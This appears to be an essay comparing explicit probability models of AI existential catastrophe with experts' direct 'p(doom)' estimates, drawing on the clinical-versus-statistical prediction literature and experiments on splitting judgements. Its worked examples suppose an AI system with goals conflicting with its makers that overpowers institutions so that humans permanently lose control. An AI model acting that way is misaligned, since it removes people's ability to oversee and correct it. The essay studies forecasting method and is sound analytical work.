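# Explicit Probability Models of AI Catastrophe Compared with Expert Intuition

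## Two ways to reach a probability of AI catastrophe

Forecasts of AI catastrophe estimate the probability that artificial intelligence kills everyone or does similarly drastic and permanent damage to humanity's future. This outcome is usually called existential catastrophe. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, count as existential any threat from which humanity could never recover its full potential, including extinction, permanent disempowerment by AI systems and a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove. Researchers call their own estimate a "p(doom)", short for probability of doom. Because existential catastrophe from AI has never happened, there is no past frequency to consult, and every estimate relies at least partly on judgement. Some forecasters estimate the overall probability directly, while others estimate the probabilities of parts of the question and calculate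 the overall figure from those.

A direct estimate is a probability given for the whole question, without calculating it from parts. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) collected several in September, after a researcher's resignation from the AI company Anthropic set off a public argument about the numbers. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, has said 10 to 20%, and Elon Musk has given figures as high as 20%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly".

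These numbers are less comparable than they look. Hubinger's has a deadline, unlike Hinton's, and it is unclear what exactly counts as "really, really badly". Readers also cannot see how any of the four arrived at a figure. According to the technology site TechSpot, Hinton told an interviewer that his 10 to 20% was "just a wild guess". In a 2024 video he said his own estimate was more than 50%, and that he got 10 to 20% after allowing for the opinions of everybody he knew. Readers who saw only the published range could not have known about this adjustment of at least 30 percentage points.

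An explicit model computes a forecast from stated inputs by stated rules, so other people can repeat the calculation. In the simplest version, the forecaster lists premises that together imply catastrophe, assigns each a probability and multiplies the probabilities, as Joseph Carlsmith did with six premises in his report on power-seeking AI. A reader who disagrees with one of the probabilities can change it and quickly recalculate the result.

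### Expertise that resists being written down

Being able to do that matters in this field because some researchers in AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend) base their conclusions on a skill they say they cannot fully explain. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes this claim bluntly in his 2022 essay for MIRI, *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of 43 points about why artificial general intelligence would probably kill everyone. He writes that he worked these things out without prompting, and calls the ability to notice lethal difficulties that way "an opaque piece of cognitive machinery" that he does not know how to train into others. He adds that reading the list cannot make someone a core alignment researcher, because that requires being able to write it from scratch.

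Yudkowsky suspects a link with "security mindset", a term from computer security. MIRI's dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017) explains the term with the example of stored passwords. An ordinarily careful engineer encrypts the password file and hides the key somewhere else. Someone with security mindset notices that the system can still reconstruct the passwords, so an attacker might get it to do so. They store only a one-way hash, a scrambled version that the system can check against what a user types but cannot turn back into the password. The first engineer also worries about attackers, but has trouble seeing how this differs from hiding the key.

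Yudkowsky has published all his reasons, and anyone can dispute them one at a time, but he gives no rule for turning his 43 points into a probability. In the edited version that MIRI published later, he is nearly certain that, with present techniques, humanity is not on course to build a powerful system that leaves anyone alive. If a reader refutes point 23, only Yudkowsky can judge how far that confidence should fall.

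Someone could have such a skill, since plenty of skilled people do things they cannot put into words. But in most trades the results show who has the skill, and *AGI Ruin* itself remarks that genius is easy to recognise in fields where good and bad results show up right away. Forecasts of AI catastrophe get almost no such feedback, so an outsider cannot tell the skill from a sincere belief in having it. The essay *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* tries to get around this by examining Yudkowsky's track record. It grants that he has probably thought about the topic longer than anyone and developed many of the first arguments, but judges that this is at least cancelled out by a series of dramatic and seemingly overconfident predictions, with one or more from each stage of his career. That judgment may be fair, but it concerns Yudkowsky's reliability and gives no reason to raise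 or lower the probability of catastrophe itself.

People who lack the skill to make such forecasts themselves can inspect an explicit model instead of just deferring to experts. The statistician Cosma Shalizi similarly argues in his notebook *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004) that the formulas courts use to predict reoffending, even if no more accurate than judges, are easier to control and improve because they are explicit and public. This is a modest case for formulas, since a forecast can be open to inspection and still be wrong.

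Yudkowsky thinks the openness can do harm. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imagined argument with the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, he complains that a long, careful report full of alternative calculations leads readers to give more authority to a method that does not work. He also declined to turn his own intuitions about timing into probabilities because he feared the numbers would be worse than the intuitions. The disagreement is therefore about accuracy. If trained judgement picks up things that an explicit model leaves out, a critic can check every line of the model and still end up further from the truth than the expert.

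### Multiplying and adding

The arithmetic behind most explicit models of catastrophe takes two rules. The first is the chain rule, which for three events reads:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

A stepwise estimate multiplies the probabilities of a series of premises, each conditional on the earlier ones. The conditional probability P(B|A) is the probability of B assuming that A has happened. Let A be that some company builds an AI system strong enough to overpower human institutions, B that the system's goals conflict with those of its makers, and C that humans permanently lose control. Suppose a forecaster gives A a probability of 50%, B 40% given A, and C 25% given both. Out of 1,000 possible futures, 500 contain the system, 200 of those also contain the conflict, and humans lose control in 50 of those 200. The estimated probability of all three happening is therefore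 5%.

Forecasters can easily drop the conditions by accident. Across all 1,000 futures, humans might lose control in only 100, because half the futures contain no system strong enough to take it. A forecaster who multiplies by this overall 10% instead of the conditional 25% gets 2%, less than half the right answer.

The rule is an identity that holds for any events in any order, so a critic can sensibly object only to the numbers or the list of premises. If catastrophe can also happen without A, B or C, the product covers only one route, and the forecaster still has to add the probabilities of the others.

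For routes that exclude each other, probabilities simply add:

P(R₁ or R₂ or R₃) = P(R₁) + P(R₂) + P(R₃)

Suppose the takeover above has a probability of 5%, a catastrophe deliberately caused with an AI-designed pathogen 2%, and a slow, irreversible slide into dependence on AI systems 1%. The total is 8% if no future contains more than one of these catastrophes. But Grey and Segerie, who sort AI risks into similar groups (misalignment, misuse and systemic risks), warn that the groups overlap. For example, misuse can corrupt an AI system's training and so produce misalignment. If 10 of the 1,000 futures contain both the takeover and the pathogen catastrophe, the sum counts those 10 twice, and the correct total is 7%. One remedy is to count each future only under the catastrophe that happens first.

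In a conjunctive model, catastrophe happens only if every condition holds, while in a disjunctive model any one condition is enough. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a topic page on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives Carlsmith's six premises as a conjunctive example and the views of Nate Soares, also of MIRI, as a disjunctive one. Catastrophe can be no more likely than the least likely condition in a conjunctive model, and no less likely than the most likely condition in a disjunctive one.

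The two forms give very different probabilities. If catastrophe requires six conditions, each 80% likely given the ones before it, its probability is 26%. If any one of six independent routes is enough, each 20% likely, its probability is 74%, because avoiding catastrophe requires all six to fail (0.8^6, or 26%). Real disasters mix the two forms, according to the topic page. For example, A and B together might be enough, and so might C alone. Anyone checking an explicit model should probably look at its structure before debating whether a premise deserves 60% or 70%.

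### How data come in and how they go together

Psychologists were comparing expert judgement with calculation long before anyone estimated the probability of AI catastrophe. In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 such comparisons and found that formulas did at least as well as trained clinicians in almost all of them. In this literature, "clinical judgement" means that an expert combines the information mentally, and "mechanical" or "statistical" prediction means that a rule combines it. In 1966 the psychologist Jack Sawyer argued that the comparisons conflated two issues. *A Test of Sawyer's Model for the Comparison of Predictive Methods* (Pederson, 1974) gives a full account of his argument.

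Meehl had asked only how the data go together to make a prediction. Sawyer wanted to know as well how somebody had collected them. Collection is mechanical when rules fixed in advance leave no room for judgement, as with test scores and personnel records, and clinical when it depends on a skilled person's impressions, as in an interview. Combination is mechanical when an equation or scoring system does the weighting, and clinical when the skilled person does. Crossing the two, and allowing for data of both sorts, gives six methods:

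| How the data are collected | Combined by a person | Combined by a rule |
|---|---|---|
| By a person's judgement | Pure clinical | Trait ratings |
| By fixed procedure | Profile interpretation | Pure statistical |
| Both | Clinical composite | Mechanical composite |

The "trait ratings" cell is the interesting one for AI forecasts because experts still judge each trait, but a formula combines their judgments. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn of patients with Hodgkin's disease, which was then usually fatal. Pathologists looked at biopsy slides, rated each on nine features they considered relevant, and also rated overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived. A formula that combined the same pathologists' nine ratings did predict survival, modestly, so those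 ratings contained useful information that the pathologists' overall ratings failed to capture.

Carlsmith's method seems to belong in the same cell, since a person judges each premise and multiplication combines the probabilities. A p(doom) that a researcher names after years of reading and conversation belongs in the "combined by a person" column. Sawyer reviewed 45 studies and found that combination by rule always equalled or beat combination by a person, however the data were collected. If the table covered everything relevant, it would almost settle the question in favor of explicit models of AI catastrophe.

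The psychologist Robert Holt, one of Sawyer's critics, thought that tables like this mislead. Pederson reports Holt's objection that clinical judgement enters at every stage of a prediction, including the choice of what to predict and what to measure. The objection applies strongly to AI catastrophe, because somebody has to decide that there are six premises and what they are. But it does not invalidate the comparison. Dawes and colleagues agree that virtually all inputs to statistical models pass through human judgement, and they would include even an expert's overall hunch as another variable, provided that somebody then tests whether the hunch predicts anything.

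### Three things called formulas

A rule's origin determines whether such a test is possible, but Sawyer's table has no column for origin. The word "formula" can refer to at least three different things.

One is a rule with weights fitted to past outcomes. Shalizi explains the procedure using heart disease. You ask doctors which features of an electrocardiogram they look at, collect past cases, and calculate what share of the patients with given features had a serious condition. The doctors choose the features, but the weights come from what happened to the patients, so a feature that doctors trust but that predicts nothing gets a weight near zero. Fitting also corrects for some errors in the inputs. If Einhorn's pathologists all rated one feature too severely, by about the same amount on every slide, a formula fitted to survival times would adjust for it.

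A stepwise estimate follows a fixed rule, which is to multiply the probabilities that experts assign to each premise. The rule comes from logic, and the result is not adjusted against past cases. If an expert puts every premise ten points too low, the product will be much too low, and nothing in the procedure will correct it.

The remaining kind is a simulation with judged parameters, which follows some process through time. The best-known example is the report on the arrival of human-level AI that Ajeya Cotra wrote for Open Philanthropy in 2020. It estimates how much computation it would take to train such a system and when somebody could afford that much. Scott Alexander's essay *Biological Anchors* gives the results as a 10% chance of "transformative AI" by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra's model forecasts only the date such AI arrives, but a forecast of catastrophe by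 some year needs a view on that date. Some of the parameters in a simulation like this come from measured trends, such as the falling price of computing, and others are educated guesses. Yudkowsky, in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, mocks the "tunable underdetermined parameters" that let such a model produce a date people already found reasonable. Whether or not that is fair to Cotra, the modeller's intuition about the answer can influence the choice of parameters when there are no outcomes to check them against.

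All three count as mechanical prediction on a broad definition. *Clinstix*, a set of lecture notes (Vrieze, 2016), defines it as using a formal algorithm that gives the same result every time for the same data, "preferably" one that builds on known relationships between those data. The word "preferably" matters because it admits models that were not fitted to past outcomes. Mechanical prediction owes its reputation to contests in which researchers knew, or later learned, what had happened to the patients, students and parolees. There are no past AI catastrophes to fit a model to, so every model of AI catastrophe is either a fixed rule applied to judgements or a simulation with judged parameters. Dawes and colleagues also recommend using feedback to correct a model once it is in use, but for extinction that feedback would come too late. Does the record of rules fitted to past outcomes give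 any reason to trust a product of judged probabilities or a simulation with judged parameters?

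## Statistical rules against expert judgement since 1954

Many of the rules that beat experts had not been fitted to past outcomes. Meehl's 1954 book covered 15 studies in which a formula combined several variables. In eight of them, the researchers had set the weights by judgement or another rough method, according to the extracts in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Comparisons between rules and experts can therefore show how much of the rules' advantage remains without outcome data.

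### A clerk against five counsellors

In one of the comparisons in Meehl's book, Theodore Sarbin tested two ways of predicting the first-quarter grades of 162 students who entered the arts college of the University of Minnesota in 1939. A clerk put each student's high-school rank and college aptitude test score into an equation with weights from an earlier group of students. Five counsellors, four of them with doctorates, divided the students among themselves and made their own predictions. They had the same two numbers, more test scores, a personality inventory, an eight-page form that the student had filled out and notes from a preliminary interview. Each counsellor also interviewed their assigned students.

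Sarbin measured accuracy by the correlation between predictions and grades, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation. For the 89 women, the equation scored .70 and the counsellors .69. For the 73 men, the equation scored .45 and the counsellors .35. Meehl wrote in 1954 that the two methods did not differ significantly. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, called the difference for the men significant, but with only 73 men, Meehl's earlier conclusion seems safer. They also argue that a tie should favour the formula because formulas usually cost less. In this case, paying a clerk to apply an equation would surely cost less than conducting 162 interviews.

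A larger study by Melton, also in Meehl's book, compared the predictions of 14 counsellors with those of a similar equation for 543 freshmen. Eleven counsellors were less accurate than the equation, and the other three were more accurate by margins that could have been due to chance. Counsellors who knew the equation's prediction before making their own tended to be slightly less accurate than the equation alone.

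The clinicians did better in only one of the studies in Meehl's book, and Grove and Meehl later rescored it as a tie because of a statistical mistake. Meehl was fairly cautious in 1954. Nearly all the studies concerned predictions of success in training, return to crime or recovery from psychosis, and he complained that too little was known about the clinicians' skill. Some experts did about as well as the formulas. In 1936, three members of the freshman dean's office at Harvard predicted the grades of 100 students, using letters of recommendation and the students' own statements as well as the numerical data, and the formula came second out of four.

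### Rules win about half the time

A much larger review, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* by Grove, Zald and colleagues, followed in 2000. It pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found that mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. Grove and Meehl, who had described the same project in 1996, reported that the mechanical method was clearly more accurate in 64 of its 136 studies, the experts were clearly more accurate in 8, and the two were about equal in the other 64. A clear advantage meant at least the difference between being right 50% and 60% of the time.

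In most of the studies, the experts had all the data used in the formula plus other information, and the formula never used data that they lacked. More experience or professional training made little difference. Grove and Meehl had hoped to find particular fields in which experts do better, but the eight studies in which experts won had nothing obvious in common. Grove and Meehl attributed those results to chance and the experts' extra information.

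Experts did slightly better in a 2006 meta-analysis by Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues. Recht (2025) reports in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* that, of the meta-analysis's 48 comparisons, 52% favoured the statistical formula, 38% were ties and 10% favoured the clinician.

Formulas beat experts about half the time, tie most of the rest and rarely lose, so the popular summary that formulas beat experts is too strong. This record is an excellent reason for a parole board with thousands of cases to use a formula, but it is weaker evidence that one particular formula will beat one particular expert, since a tie is about as likely as a win.

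### Which advantages need outcome data

The formulas' success is usually attributed to three advantages over experts. A formula's answers do not vary with boredom, fatigue and mood, as an expert's do. Fitting the formula to past outcomes corrects the weight it gives each factor. The formula also omits vivid details that may sway an expert, such as a charming interview, or counts them at their normal weight.

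*Man versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) isolated the effect of consistency on the accuracy of expert judgement. It used data on 861 psychiatric patients, each with a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had used each patient's 11 scores on the MMPI, a personality questionnaire, to rate how psychotic the patient seemed. For each psychologist, Goldberg calculated the weights on the 11 scores that best reproduced that psychologist's ratings, without using the true diagnoses. The resulting formula predicted the diagnoses better than the psychologist it was based on for 86% of the psychologists. When Goldberg built the formulas from a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, the formulas were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

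His analysis rests on an equation for the psychologist's accuracy, r:

r = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

- Rₑ is the accuracy of the best possible weighted sum of the 11 scores (.46).
- Rₛ is how closely a weighted sum can reproduce the psychologist's ratings (.77 on average). It falls when the psychologist weights the scores differently from one patient to the next.
- G is the correlation between the predictions of those two sums (.68).
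- C measures whether the psychologist's departures from their own formula picked up anything about the diagnosis that the best sum missed (.08).

The imitating formula has an accuracy of G × Rₑ, or .31. For the psychologist, the first term multiplies this by .77, giving .24, and the second term adds about .05. The total is close to the .28 Goldberg measured. So the average psychologist had some insight beyond the formula, but lost more accuracy through inconsistency than that insight added.

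Consistency explains only a small part of the gap in this case. Replacing each psychologist with a formula that consistently imitated their ratings raised average accuracy from .28 to .31, whereas weights fitted to the diagnoses reached .46. Averaging the 29 psychologists' ratings gave an accuracy of .35, and a formula that imitated this average reached .33. If forecasts of AI catastrophe behave similarly, averaging many direct estimates might remove much of the noise without an explicit model.

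Did the psychologists' own weights contribute anything? In 1979 Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compared formulas that imitated judges with formulas whose weights he and a colleague had drawn at random. The only expert knowledge in the random formulas was the direction of each variable, for instance that better test scores point to better grades. They averaged the results of 10,000 random formulas for each task. They also tried equal weights, after putting all the variables on a common scale. These are the correlations with the true outcomes for the four tasks that involved predictions about people:

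| Task | Judges | Formulas imitating the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis, 29 psychologists | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Graduate grades, 80 students at Illinois as judges | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Graduate grades, 41 students at Oregon as judges | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Later faculty ratings, admissions committee | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |

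Random weights did about as well as the judges' weights or better, and equal weights beat both. Weighted sums of the same variables can correlate highly even when their weights differ. If X and Y are unrelated, for example, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of .80. Fitted weights did best only for the psychiatric patients, where there were 861 cases for 11 variables. Dawes estimates that fitting may need as many as 15 or 20 cases per variable before it improves on equal weights.

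Equal weights had already been used in 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess predicted how men on parole in Illinois would behave by counting how many of 21 factors were in their favour. Accounts of his results differ. Meehl reports that the count was right for 76% of predicted successes and 69% of predicted failures, while Recht reports 86% and 51%. Two prison psychiatrists were right for 85% and 80% of their predicted successes, but for only 30% and 51% of their predicted failures. They also left out doubtful cases, while Burgess made a prediction for everyone.

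A statistical rule can be consistent and ignore vivid details without outcome data. These two advantages are hard to separate, because an interviewer swayed by one candidate's charm just looks inconsistent in Goldberg's equation. Finding the correct weights does require outcome data, usually a lot of it, although experts can often say whether each factor should raise or lower the prediction, and the rule can then weight the factors equally.

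These results are less encouraging for explicit models of AI catastrophe than they seem, because Goldberg and Dawes measured accuracy by correlation. Correlation measures whether higher predictions go with higher outcomes, so it stays the same if every prediction is halved. Dawes defends it on the grounds that most social decisions involve picking the best from a set of alternatives. An admissions committee, for example, only needs to know which applicants are better. But someone estimating the probability of AI catastrophe needs to know whether it is 1% or 50%, and a formula with equal or random weights could rank a thousand cases well even if its predictions were far too high or too low overall.

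Dawes recommended statistical formulas even for outcomes that nobody can measure yet, such as doctoral applicants' eventual professional fulfilment, which cannot be assessed until at least 20 years after they graduate. Critics suspected that formulas would do worse on distant, important outcomes than on grades and diagnoses. Dawes replied that the distant future is harder to predict by either method, so experts would overtake formulas only if the formulas' accuracy fell faster, and he knew of no evidence that it did. His reply is reasonable, but there was little evidence against a faster fall either, because the studies had used short-term outcomes.

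### Human ratings and political forecasts

The comparisons most similar to AI forecasts are those like Einhorn's, in which a rule combines experts' ratings. Grove and Meehl describe an early one, Wittman's 1941 study of electroshock therapy for schizophrenia. Wittman's scale combined 30 items rated from the patient's history and a psychiatric examination. Some were very subjective, such as whether the patient had an "anal-erotic" or "oral-erotic" character. The weights were also judgements, based on the importance given to each item in earlier studies. The scale correctly classified 90% of the 56 patients who went into remission, compared with 52% for the psychiatric staff. For the 139 patients who did not improve, the figures were 85% and 49%. The scale did worst on patients who improved slightly, with 46% correct to the staff's 34%.

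Modern evidence comes mostly from hiring and university admissions. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) combined 25 samples from 17 studies in which experts and a formula used the same kinds of information, such as test scores, interviews and ratings of work exercises. For job performance, the formulas' predictions had an average correlation of .44 with the outcome, compared with .28 for the experts' predictions. The gap was smaller for university grades (.58 against .48) and almost disappeared for a mixed group of other academic outcomes (.47 against .46). The experts knew the jobs and organisations, and in many cases they had more information about the applicants than the formula used.

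Some of those formulas had weights fitted to outcomes. But five of the nine samples on job performance used equal weights, and the formula beat the experts in all five, by .07 to .12. Kuncel and colleagues advise organisations with few past cases to take weights from the research literature or from experts, preferably averaging several experts, and to apply them mechanically. This is probably the best evidence in the literature for calculating a probability of catastrophe from expert judgements instead of asking experts for it directly.

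Rating someone's leadership is easier than making the judgements the AI models require, because the assessor has usually just watched that person lead a group exercise. A forecaster who gives 40% to a premise about the goals of future AI systems has observed nothing comparable. A rule can preserve the information in its inputs but cannot add to it. Whether people judge the parts of a question about AI catastrophe better than the whole is a matter for separate experiments.

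Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) examined forecasts of world affairs by 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. They gave probabilities for future events, typically that something would stay about the same, increase or decrease. Tetlock compared their forecasts with rules, such as assuming that the recent trend would continue, and with statistical models of how each quantity had changed over time. By one of his measures, the best human forecasters could barely explain 20% of the variation in outcomes, while crude extrapolation explained 25 to 30% and the statistical models explained 47%.

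The political experts Tetlock studied seem much closer to AI forecasters than admissions committees do. They were forecasting a complicated world in which actors respond to each other, and most of them were confident. But the rules that beat them used historical data. A model can forecast a country's growth or military spending next year from decades of past figures, whereas there is no series of past AI takeovers to extrapolate. Tetlock's results are better evidence against trusting direct estimates than for trusting a model built without data.

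### Broken legs and trained intuition

Meehl himself made the best-known argument for expert judgement. Suppose records show that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows this should put the probability close to zero, but a formula with no variable for broken legs will still give 90%.

Meehl accepted that clinicians sometimes notice facts a formula leaves out, such as a broken leg. He proposed counting how often they are right when they declare a case special, and ignoring their exceptions if they do worse than the formula in those cases. Melton's counsellors knew the equation's predictions and, on the whole, made them slightly worse. In Grove's meta-analysis, most of the experts had information the formula lacked, yet they were more accurate in only 8 of 136 studies. Real exceptions are apparently much rarer than experts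 think.

Many warnings about AI are broken-leg arguments. The record of earlier technologies, none of which killed everyone, may be a poor guide to AI because none of them could outthink people. This argument could easily be right, but Meehl's test cannot settle it, because the test requires many exceptions made by the same expert and this is a single case. The nearest substitute is the expert's record on other questions.

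Daniel Kahneman was known for studying the failures of expert intuition, and Gary Klein for studying its successes, especially among fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that intuition deserves trust only when the environment contains reliable cues to what will happen and the expert has had plenty of practice learning them, with quick and clear feedback. A fire commander soon sees whether a floor collapses, but long-range political forecasters mostly lack both the cues and the feedback. Kahneman and Klein also warned that experts' confidence is a poor guide to whether their intuitions are sound.

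Direct estimates of the probability of catastrophe fail at least the second requirement, because forecasters get no feedback on the catastrophe itself. Even superforecasters, people selected for accuracy in tournaments, have earned their records mostly on questions that resolved within months or a few years. A stepwise estimate has the same problem when the same people supply the probabilities for its premises, but it has an advantage for premises that can be checked fairly soon, such as whether companies will build AI agents that carry out long plans.

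### Why the scoring favours formulas

The computer scientist Benjamin Recht thinks Meehl set up the contest in a way that favoured the formula. He derives Meehl's result from three conditions: there are only a few possible outcomes, a machine can take in all the data, and the method with the best average performance wins.

A small example contains most of his argument. Suppose 100 parolees have identical records and 30 of them reoffend. The Brier score, a common way of scoring probability forecasts, takes the squared difference between the forecast and what happened, counting a reoffence as 1 and no reoffence as 0. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives every man the same probability p, the average score is:

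0.3 × (1 − p)² + 0.7 × p²

The average squared error is lowest, at 0.21, when the forecast p is 0.3, the group's actual rate of reoffending. With many groups, the overall error is a weighted average of the groups' errors, so the best forecast for each group is its own rate. Recht shows that the same holds for every scoring system in which honest probabilities give the best expected score.

Suppose an expert gives half of the men 10% and the other half 50%, but cannot tell them apart. The score rises to 0.25. The expert could avoid this loss without any outcome data by giving everyone 30%, the average of the two forecasts, which is again the benefit of consistency. But someone can know that 30% is the right average only by counting what earlier parolees did, and only if the new ones resemble them. If the expert can tell the men apart, they must have noticed something missing from the records,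 and Meehl's rules require adding it to the formula's data as well.

"Rigged" seems a little harsh. Recht's proof establishes that the best possible forecast is a rate, but experiments were needed to show that ordinary formulas usually come closer to that rate than experts do. He is right, however, that the result depends heavily on the set-up. Meehl considered clinicians indispensable for open-ended questions. And if new cases are completely unlike past ones, Recht writes, "both the clinician and the actuary are stuck". That describes AI catastrophe quite well, because it is a single case with no earlier group to supply a rate. The proof therefore gives no reason to prefer an explicit model over an expert, or the reverse.

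### The conditions behind the record

The formulas earned their reputation under these conditions:

1. **Recorded outcomes.** Researchers knew what had happened, or found out later. Goldberg meant his method for tasks without outcome data, but he had to test it on patients with known diagnoses and assume that it would work elsewhere.
2. **Many similar cases.** Sarbin had 162 students and Goldberg 861 patients. The cases also have to stay similar. Recht warns that fitted formulas can lose their accuracy within a few years as the population changes, though Kuncel and colleagues reply that in hiring the main dimensions of job performance have been stable and weighted sums tolerate outdated weights.
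3. **A fixed rule.** The formula treated every case in the same way, and nobody could adjust an individual prediction because it looked wrong.
4. **A closed list of outcomes.** A parolee reoffends or does not, and a student's grade falls somewhere on a known scale. Nobody had to work out what kinds of outcome were possible.
5. **Scoring on average.** A formula could miss every broken leg and still win.

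## Experiments on splitting one judgement into several

Models of AI catastrophe meet almost none of these conditions. But a stepwise estimate also depends on people judging the parts of a question better than the whole, and psychologists can test whether they do without data on past catastrophes. One group answers the whole question, another answers the parts, and the experimenter calculates an overall answer from the second group's responses.

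### Polaroid film and postcards

*The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments* (Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon, 1975) reports an early test of this kind with 151 students at the Wharton School. One question asked how many rolls of Polaroid colour film Americans used in 1970. About half the students guessed the number directly. The others estimated the population, the size of an average family, the share of families with a camera, the share of those with a Polaroid, the rolls each owner used and the share of the film that was colour. Dividing the population by family size and multiplying by the other answers gives the number of rolls.

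The researchers scored each answer by dividing the larger of the estimate and the true value by the smaller, so an error ratio of 5 means the estimate was five times too high or five times too low. In the first of three groups, splitting the question cut the median error ratio from 21.1 to 2.1 for the question about film and from 103.2 to 2.1 for the one about pounds of tobacco grown. Across all groups and questions, the split version did significantly better in nine of 13 comparisons and worse in one.

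Splitting helped most on the questions the students knew least about. It made almost no difference to estimates of the number of American families, which direct guesses already got right to within a factor of 1.3 or 1.4. The hardest question was how many handwritten postcards Philadelphia high schools sent to a radio station in a contest to win a free rock concert. The answer was 66.5 million. In one group, the median direct guess was off by a factor of 831, and the median split estimate was off by a factor of 148, which was much better but still too inaccurate to be useful.

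Some of the gain may have come from thinking for longer. Armstrong and colleagues told the third group to use the full 15 minutes, and it gained least from splitting the film and tobacco questions. They also changed the wording and order of the questions for that group, so this is only weak evidence. They chose how to split the questions themselves, picking parts that people know something about. In a side test, 11 students who had to break up two problems on their own did worse than 11 who received a ready-made breakdown, though the difference could have been due to chance.

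### When the parts are as hard as the whole

Armstrong later found that splitting a judgement was riskier than he had thought. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) gave ten questions to 280 people who had answered advertisements in a student newspaper. The two researchers expected splitting to help only when the answer was a huge number that people were very unsure about. The table gives the average error ratios.

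| Quantity | True value | Direct estimate | Split estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bushels of wheat grown in the world per year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
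| Area of the United States in square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Bank failures in 1993 | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Argentine immigrants per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin in inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

Splitting the judgement improved estimates for five of the six large numbers and worsened them for three of the four small ones. MacGregor and Armstrong report a roughly 20-fold gain on the large numbers, but they calculated it by subtracting one error ratio from the other. Dividing the ratios gives an average gain of between four- and fivefold.

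Splitting failed worst on the question about Argentine immigrants, where it made the error almost ten times as large. People disagreed about each part as widely as they did about the total, and the errors multiplied. Even estimates of the United States population, which the researchers had assumed everybody knew, were off by a factor of about two. Errors in the same direction are especially harmful when the parts are multiplied. If two parts are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high.

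MacGregor and Armstrong therefore recommend splitting only when people are very unsure of the answer, the answer is probably extreme, and the parts are easier to estimate than the whole. Splitting did little to help people judge their own accuracy. People who estimated the whole directly expected 38.9% of their answers to be within 10% of the truth, and 10.9% were. For those who estimated the parts, the figures were 32.6% and 9.0%.

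Forecasts of AI catastrophe easily meet the first requirement but may not meet the second, since most published estimates lie between 1% and 99%, a range in which people are used to thinking. The large gains in these experiments came from preventing guesses that were wrong by a factor of 20 or 90, whereas a forecast of 20% can be too low by a factor of five at most. Splitting would help more if the true probability were one in a million, because people have as little feeling for tiny numbers as for huge ones. It also looks more promising for estimating very large quantities, such as the computation needed to train a human-level AI system.

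### Random errors and shared ones

Splitting can help with ordinary probabilities too, by averaging out random error. One way of splitting uses a related event B to estimate the probability of A:

P(A) = P(B) × P(A|B) + P(not B) × P(A|not B)

Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that governments agree to slow AI development, a 10% chance of catastrophe if they do, and a 30% chance if they do not. The overall chance of catastrophe is then 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 30%, or 20%.

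Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988), in *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, derived an expression for the random error in such an answer from the properties of its parts. A simplified calculation shows why the parts matter. Let b be the probability of B, and let x and y be the probabilities of A with and without B. If people judge each of the three with an independent random error of typical size e, the error in the answer is approximately:

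e × √(b² + (1 − b)² + (x − y)²)

In the example, this comes to 0.73e, so splitting removes about a quarter of the random error of a direct estimate. If the agreement were 90% likely, the error would be 0.93e, because the answer would depend almost entirely on one of the two conditional estimates. If instead catastrophe were 5% likely with the agreement and 85% likely without it, the error would be 1.07e, slightly worse than that of a direct estimate, because a small mistake about the agreement's probability would change the answer a lot.

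*Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher, 1996) reports two experiments that tested the method on graduate business students. The students gave probabilities for 32 general knowledge questions, either directly or by way of a related event, and later answered the same questionnaire again. Estimates made by way of the related event changed less between the two occasions and were more accurate by a squared-error score. The researchers attribute the improvement to less random error and a weaker tendency to give overly extreme probabilities.

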